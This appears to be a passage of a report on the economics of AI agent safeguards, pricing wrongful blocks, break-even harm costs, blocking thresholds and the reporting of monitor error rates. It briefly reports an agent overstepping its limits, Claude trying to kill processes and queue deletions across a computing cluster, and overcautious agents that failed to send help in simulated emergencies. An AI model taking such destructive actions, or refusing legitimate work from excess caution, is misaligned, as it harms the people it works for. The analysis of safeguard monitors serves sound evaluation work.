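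If an engineer whose time costs $90 an hour spends ten minutes reading a denial, deciding what to do and getting back to other work, the interruption costs $15. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that plan machine maintenance, prices needless human reviews in the same way. Setting the safeguard to send 5% of sound decisions to a person added $1.33 to the cost of each decision, and setting it to 20% added $7.44. If the actual rates matched those settings, each needless review cost roughly $27 to $37. The paper calls the labour rate a modelling choice and notes that operators can rescale the results to their own rates.

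Only the time a user spends attending to an interruption counts toward its price. If an agent asks a question at midnight and the user answers at eight, the user has not spent eight hours on it. The delay matters only if someone needed the result sooner.

Anthropic's economic research estimates the value of Claude Code tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings, and a company can use the same method to price a lost task. By this measure, the typical task rose in value by about 25% over the seven months to April 2026, so a company using such a figure should update it often. The freelance price is also an upper limit on most losses. If the user can finish the blocked work by hand in half an hour, the loss is $45 of time, even if a freelancer would have charged $150.

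Support costs depend more on the number of distinct causes than on the number of blocks. One storage server missing from the trusted list can cause hundreds of blocks but only one request to an administrator. If 1 wrongful block in 50 leads to a request that takes 20 minutes, support adds $0.60 per wrongful block. Including the time the user spends writing the request under interruption as well would count it twice.

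For a vendor, the price of a wrongful block should include the profit lost when customers leave. Suppose a subscriber brings in $20 of profit a month and would have stayed another year. A wrongful block that raises the chance of leaving by half a percentage point then costs the vendor $1.20 in expected profit. No published experiment has measured how much a wrongful block raises that chance. A company whose own engineers use the agent loses no customers this way, so it should leave this cost out.

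### Measuring every cost from the same starting point

These terms are easy to add up wrongly. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example from a well-known data set of loan applicants. The published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. The 1 is the profit the bank missed. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost.

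The error changes the totals. If the bank meets one customer of each of the four kinds, it gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If it lends to four people who all repay, it gains 4. The true difference is 8, but the published costs give 6.

An evaluator makes the same mistake by counting the cost of the interruption and the unfinished task only when a block is wrongful. A rightful block also interrupts people and can leave work unfinished. Leaving out these costs hardly matters in the running example, where 83 rightful blocks at $13 each cost about $1,100. It would matter a lot in the test by Ji and colleagues, where more than half of the classifier's blocks were right.

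Running the check costs money on every action, whether or not it blocks anything, so the expense belongs in the total cost of the safeguard and not in the price of a wrongful block. Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on its individual and Team plans in August 2026, so it pays for them itself on those plans.

The evaluator also has to decide what the safeguard replaces. Every wrongful block is an added cost compared with bypass mode, but the safeguard may save money compared with permission prompts, even if it stops no harm. Answering a million prompts at five seconds each would take an engineer about 1,400 hours, worth about $125,000. Allow rules would remove many of those prompts, so the real saving is smaller. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Anthropic says that business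 users of auto mode ship about 25% more proposed code changes, but the keenest users may also be the most likely to turn it on.

### The running example in dollars

The company in the running example has 4,000 wrongful blocks in 10,000 sessions. The table assumes that its agents recover four times in seven, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and that a tenth of interruptions end in a lost task. The dollar figures are all assumed too.

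| Outcome | Wrongful blocks | Assumed cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recovers | 2,286 | $0.20 | $457 |
| Agent interrupts the user | 1,714 | $15 | $25,714 |
| Task is also lost | 171 of the 1,714 | $150 | $25,714 |
| All wrongful blocks | 4,000 | $12.97 on average | $51,886 |

Wrongful blocks therefore cost about $52,000, or $13 each. The safeguard also stopped 83 harmful actions, so it breaks even if those would have cost about $625 each on average to repair, which is about seven hours of an engineer's time.

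Some harms cost far more. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. If 300 chips had each lost two days of work at $2.50 an hour, the loss would have been $36,000, about 70% of the cost of all 4,000 wrongful blocks. Saved copies of the work would have reduced the loss. Anthropic chose this incident to promote auto mode, so it can't be used to estimate the average cost of a harm.

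The total depends heavily on how often a person gets involved. If a false positive "costs a single retry", as Anthropic puts it, the 4,000 wrongful blocks cost $800 in total, and the safeguard breaks even if each harm it stops would have cost about $10. The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges for the recovery share and the catch rate are the statistical intervals around the published figures, and the other ranges are guesses.

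| Input | Central value | Range | Total cost of wrongful blocks | Break-even cost per harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | $0.20 | $0.05 to $2 | $51,500 to $56,000 | $621 to $675 |
| Interruption | $15 | $5 to $30 | $34,700 to $77,600 | $419 to $935 |
| Share of interruptions that lose the task | 10% | 2% to 30% | $31,300 to $103,300 | $377 to $1,245 |
| Share of blocks the agent recovers from | 57% | 84% to 25% | $19,900 to $90,200 | $239 to $1,087 |
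| Catch rate | 83% | 91% to 70% | $51,900 | $570 to $741 |
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $51,900 | $62 to $6,250 |

A tenfold increase in the price of a retry raises the total cost by only 8%. Among the cost inputs, the recovery share affects the total most, because each block the agent fails to recover from causes an interruption and risks losing the task. A 10% rise in the number of those blocks raises the total by almost 10%, while a 10% rise in the cost of an interruption raises it by 5%. However, the recovery share is estimated from only seven denials.

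The break-even depends most on the base rate, which is how often agents attempt something harmful. Setting the first four inputs in the table to their cheapest values lowers the break-even to $64, and setting all four to their most expensive raises it to about $2,700. Varying the base rate alone moves it from $62 to $6,250. A company deciding whether its safeguard is worth having should therefore work hardest on measuring its own base rate.

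The same arithmetic gives the highest false positive rate that a safeguard can afford. With *b* the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *H* the cost of a missed harm, the safeguard pays for itself only if its false positive rate is below

*b*(1 − *m*)*H* / [(1 − *b*)*C*].

In the example this limit is 0.4% when a harm costs $625 and 6.4% when it costs $10,000.

The acceptable rate of false alarms can be low. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that stop a simulated robot arm and restart its task when they predict failure. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. One monitor, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised the cost of each completed task above that of never intervening.

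The limit was so low because a failed attempt simply ran out of time. Stopping it early saved only the remaining seconds, while a false alarm ended an attempt that would have succeeded. The monitors did better on the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on the alarms saved money. An agent safeguard that mostly prevents minor damage would face the same problem.

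### Coverage

A safeguard stops nothing in sessions where it is switched off, so the share of harmful actions it stops is its catch rate multiplied by the share of sessions it runs in. For example, a strict safeguard that catches 89% of harmful actions but runs in 75% of sessions stops 67% overall. A looser one that catches 80% and runs in 95% of sessions stops 76%. The strict safeguard would need to run in about 85% of sessions to match that.

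The 89% is auto mode's catch rate in Anthropic's study with paid testers. The 75% is the share of Claude Code sessions that did not start in bypass mode, though many of those relied on permission prompts rather than auto mode. The figures for the looser safeguard are invented.

This calculation assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly over sessions. If bypass sessions contain twice as many actions as others, at the same risk per action, the strict safeguard covers 60% of the risk and stops 53% of the harm. If people switch it off only on disposable machines that hold nothing of value, it covers all the risk and stops 89% of the harm. If harm is spread evenly but the other 25% of sessions use permission prompts, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests as the testers did, the two safeguards together stop about 70% of the harm.

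Coverage can also be used to price the lost protection, *P*. Suppose 1 wrongful block in 50 leads the user to run 20 later sessions in bypass mode, which is 0.4 unprotected sessions per wrongful block. In the running example, the safeguard stops 0.0083 harmful actions per session. If each would have cost $10,000, the safeguard prevents $83 of harm per session. An unprotected session loses that benefit but avoids about $5 in wrongful blocks, so the net loss is $78 per session, or $31 per wrongful block. This is more than twice the direct cost of $13.

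At $625 per harm, the protection is worth as much as the avoided blocks, so switching the safeguard off has no net cost. Therefore, if risk is spread evenly, lost coverage makes a worthwhile safeguard less valuable but can't make it worthless. Lost coverage matters most when choosing between a strict safeguard and a loose one. An evaluator should either add *P* to the price of each block or multiply the prevented harm by coverage, because doing both counts the same loss twice.

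### The threshold for blocking

So far the error rates have been fixed. A company that can adjust its safeguard also has to decide how sure it must be before it blocks. Suppose an action has probability *p* of being harmful. Blocking it costs *C* if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*)*C*. Allowing it costs *H* if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is *pH*. Blocking is cheaper when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

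*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

This is the two-outcome case of Elkan's rule that the best decision has the lowest expected cost. If rightful blocks also cost something, *H* is the damage from a missed harm minus the cost of a rightful block.

With *C* at $13, the safeguard should block an action once the probability of harm reaches about 11% if the harm would cost $100, 2% if it would cost $625, and 0.13% if it would cost $10,000. When the potential harm is large, it can therefore be right to block an action that is almost certainly harmless.

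The safeguard's precision in the running example is also 2%, because the safeguard just breaks even. A safeguard that breaks even overall can still contain rules that lose money. Suppose one rule accounts for 2,000 of the 4,000 wrongful blocks but only 2 of the 83 catches. Removing it would save $26,000 and let through two harmful actions at $625 each, or $1,250 of harm. A company should therefore apply the threshold to each rule separately.

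The threshold should also vary with the stakes. Elkan illustrates this with card payments, assuming that the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by annoying an honest customer with a refusal. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is honest and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but should refuse a $10,000 payment if the chance is above 2%.

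Noyan tested stakes-based thresholds for agents, requiring a classifier to be more confident before it granted a riskier permission. As the thresholds loosened, more tasks got all the permissions they needed, but each extra task added more risk. Each unnecessary permission scored 1 to 3 points by risk. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, a flat cut-off of 0.8 gave 78% of tasks all the permissions they needed and left 0.67 points of unnecessary permissions per task. Lowering the cut-off for less risky permissions raised these figures to 86% and 0.91, which is 3 points for each extra task. The last loosening raised them from 89% to 90% and from 1.26 to 2.88, which is 162 points for each extra task.

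### Getting a probability worth using

The threshold works only if the probability is accurate for the traffic at hand. More information about each case helps. The fraud model that Wedge and colleagues built, which added each card's history, made 54% fewer false declines than BBVA's existing system and by their estimate saved about €190,000. The base rate matters too, because a classifier tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions will be far too suspicious in ordinary use. Elkan proves how to correct for this when only the base rate has changed. In terms of odds,

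odds in use = odds in the test × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in the test).

If the classifier rates an action 99% likely to be harmful on a balanced test, the odds of harm are 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, those odds fall to about 1 to 101, a probability of about 1%. That probability is too low to justify a block if the harm would cost $625, but more than high enough if it would cost $10,000.

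Telling a language model how harmful each kind of error is can also change its estimate of the risk. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four AI code reviewers how likely each of 400 proposed changes was to fail its tests. They then repeated the question, adding that accepting a bad change was ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That should lower the threshold for rejecting a change from 50% to about 9% without affecting the probability. But the stated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, some up and some down. Much of that was ordinary variation between runs, since the movement was only 2 to 7 points larger than when the same question was repeated unchanged.

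When the reviewers knew the costs, their decisions were worse than rejecting every change. Losses fell for all four when ordinary code applied the threshold to probabilities they had given under equal costs. One reviewer, from Mistral, gave the exact threshold as its probability in 37 of the 80 cases where the prompt stated the threshold, and in none of the matched cases where it did not.

Kudum and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model only for the risk and applying the costs in code. At ten-to-one costs, the resulting system still accepted nothing, because half the changes were faulty by design and none looked safe enough to pass the 9% threshold. In ordinary agent traffic, where most actions are obviously harmless, the same cost ratio would block very little.

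The finding is relevant to auto mode's first stage, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking. That instruction mixes the estimate of risk with a preference about which errors are worse, so nobody can adjust one without changing the other.

### Choosing between auto mode's two stages

Anthropic's published error rates provide a way to test whether the slower second stage is worth having. With the quick first stage alone, the classifier would miss 6.6% of harmful actions instead of 17%, but it would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions instead of 0.4%, or 810 more for every 10,000.

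In the running example, removing the second stage would stop about 10.4 more harmful actions and add about 81,000 wrongful blocks, or about 7,800 wrongful blocks for each additional harmful action stopped. Removing the stage is therefore worthwhile only if a missed harmful action costs more than 7,800 times as much as a wrongful block. At $13 per wrongful block, that is about $101,000.

The threshold rule gives the same answer. Of the actions the first stage would block but the second stage releases, about 1 in 7,800 is harmful. At that probability, blocking makes sense only when *H* is at least 7,800 times *C*.

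The third option in the comparison is bypass mode, which has no safeguard and is cheapest if the average harm costs less than $625. Between $625 and $101,000, using both stages is cheapest. Above $101,000, the first stage alone is cheapest, despite about 8.5 wrongful blocks per session. If the average harm costs less than about $11,800, the first stage alone is worse than no safeguard.

These boundaries depend on how often reviewed actions are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 were harmful, the first stage alone would become worth using when a missed harm costs about $10,000, and at 1 in 100, when it costs about $1,000. The boundaries are also calculated at $13 per wrongful block, however many there are. With an 8.5% chance of a wrongful block on every action, about 5% of sessions would reach Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row even if the blocks were independent, and users would probably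 turn the safeguard off long before that.

The miss rates come from only 52 actions. The 17% rate corresponds to nine misses. The 6.6% rate doesn't match a whole number of misses, so it may be an average over several runs, but it amounts to three or four. The case for removing the second stage therefore depends on about five actions. The 95% interval for five in 52 is about 4% to 21%, so the required cost ratio could be anywhere from roughly 3,900 to 19,000.

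Anthropic also tested 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The first stage missed 1.8% of them and the full classifier missed 5.7%. This gap is smaller, so the required ratio rises to about 21,000, or $270,000 per missed leak. A leak of a company's customer records could easily cost that much, but a leaked debugging script would not. A company could therefore let the first stage decide alone on the few kinds of action where a miss would be ruinous, and use both stages for everything else.

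### Rare and irreversible harms

The average cost of observed harms is a poor guide when a few harms account for most of the damage. Suppose 999 in 1,000 harmful actions cost $100 each and the other one costs $10 million. The average is about $10,100, so the safeguard in the running example prevents about $838,000 of expected harm for $52,000 of wrongful blocks. But a company that examined the 83 harmful actions it had stopped would have a 92% chance of finding no $10 million action among them. In that case, it would count about $8,300 of prevented harm and conclude that the safeguard costs six times what it saves.

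Ordinary records therefore aren't enough to decide whether to guard against such harms. The company has to estimate separately the largest plausible loss and how likely it is. Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions rated severity from 0 to 10, where 0 was something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 was deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was leaking a company's entire source code. Such a scale helps to sort harms, but averaging the scores would understate the worst ones, since a harm rated 10 may cost thousands of times as much as one rated 5.

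The case for accepting many wrongful blocks is strongest when the harm can't be undone. A user can approve a wrongly blocked deletion a minute later, but nobody can reverse a wrongly allowed one if no backup exists. Maximising expected savings also treats one $10 million loss the same as 10,000 losses of $1,000 spread over several years, although the single loss is worse for a small company that couldn't survive it.

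These blocks can be cheap if they are confined to a few kinds of action. Suppose 1,000 of the million reviewed actions in the running example could destroy production data. Blocking all of them costs $13,000 at $13 each, which is worth it if there is more than about a 1 in 770 chance that one of the actions would cause a $10 million loss. If each block also lost a task, the total cost would be $165,000, and the chance would have to be more than about 1 in 60.

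Anthropic's policy follows similar reasoning. Auto mode never approves actions that it classifies as sending code or secrets outside, even at the user's request, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A user whom auto mode wrongly stops from sharing a file has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Users who leave and forget to turn it back on lose its protection against everything else.

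A large enough assumed harm would justify blocking almost anything. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assumed that a false alarm costs 1 unit and a catastrophic miss costs 50. On 125 hand-picked agent actions, two thirds of them risky, the lowest-cost policy was to send almost everything to a human. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio produced this result.

Turan also simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. Nobody has fitted this model to real people, and its output depends on the assumed rate of fatigue. Still, it accounts for the way each needless request can make the reviewer worse at judging the next one, which a fixed *C* leaves out.

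Wrongful blocks can be irreversible too. In *SentryBench*, Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed (2026) tested agents that handle simulated emergency calls, where failing to send help may be fatal. Without any added safeguard, the three models failed to act on 37.5% to 62.5% of the genuine emergencies. Telling them not to act when in doubt raised the failure rate to 65% for one model and 100% for the other two, while reducing the attack success rate by at most 3.7 points. This instruction gave the highest total harm for every model.

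A more selective safeguard, which sent an action to a human only when the input showed signs of manipulation, led to the least harm for two models and the same harm as having no safeguard for the third. The researchers designed that safeguard and chose the cost weights, and they tested two of the models on only 45 scenarios. But the result follows from the threshold rule, because when *C* and *H* are about equal, a safeguard should block only if harm is more likely than not.

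It is often better to reduce the harm. If a system saves a copy of the data before each deletion, a mistaken deletion means an hour of restoration instead of a month of lost work. This lowers *H* and raises the threshold, so the safeguard can let more harmless deletions through.

### What an honest report should contain

A report on a safeguard should first state what the safeguard replaces, whether bypass mode or permission prompts, and what traffic the evaluator measured it on. It should give the number of wrongful blocks, the number of harmless actions and the interval around the rate, and explain how reviewers decided that a block was wrongful. If reviewers disagreed, it should show the result under both strict and lenient labels. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one, a difference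 large enough to change the verdict on many blocks.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms on a set of agent tasks gave 18.7% to 20.0% on fresh cases. A report should therefore give its false alarm rate on data not used to set the threshold. It also needs to say whether the rate is per action or per session.

By Gao's formula, an evaluator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence, and about 750 to keep them below 0.4%. Repeated actions from one task don't count as independent cases.

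The report should give the number of wrongful blocks that ended in recovery, an interruption or a lost task, and mark each price as measured or assumed. It should also show who bears each cost, and include harm to outsiders even if the company would never pay for it. Readers can then replace the $90 an hour or the $150 task with their own figures.

To measure benefits, the analysis should estimate prevented harm from a reviewed sample of blocked actions and report residual harm separately. It should describe the largest harms individually instead of averaging them, and show how the estimate would change if the sample had missed one. It should also report coverage as a share of actions and address whether the unprotected sessions were riskier than the rest.

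The conclusion should give a break-even figure with a range, such as $625 per harm stopped and $62 to $6,250 depending on the base rate, because a single net saving would not show how much the result depends on guesses. A company that reports on a safeguard it sells should publish the counts behind its percentages so that customers can redo the calculation with their own base rates.
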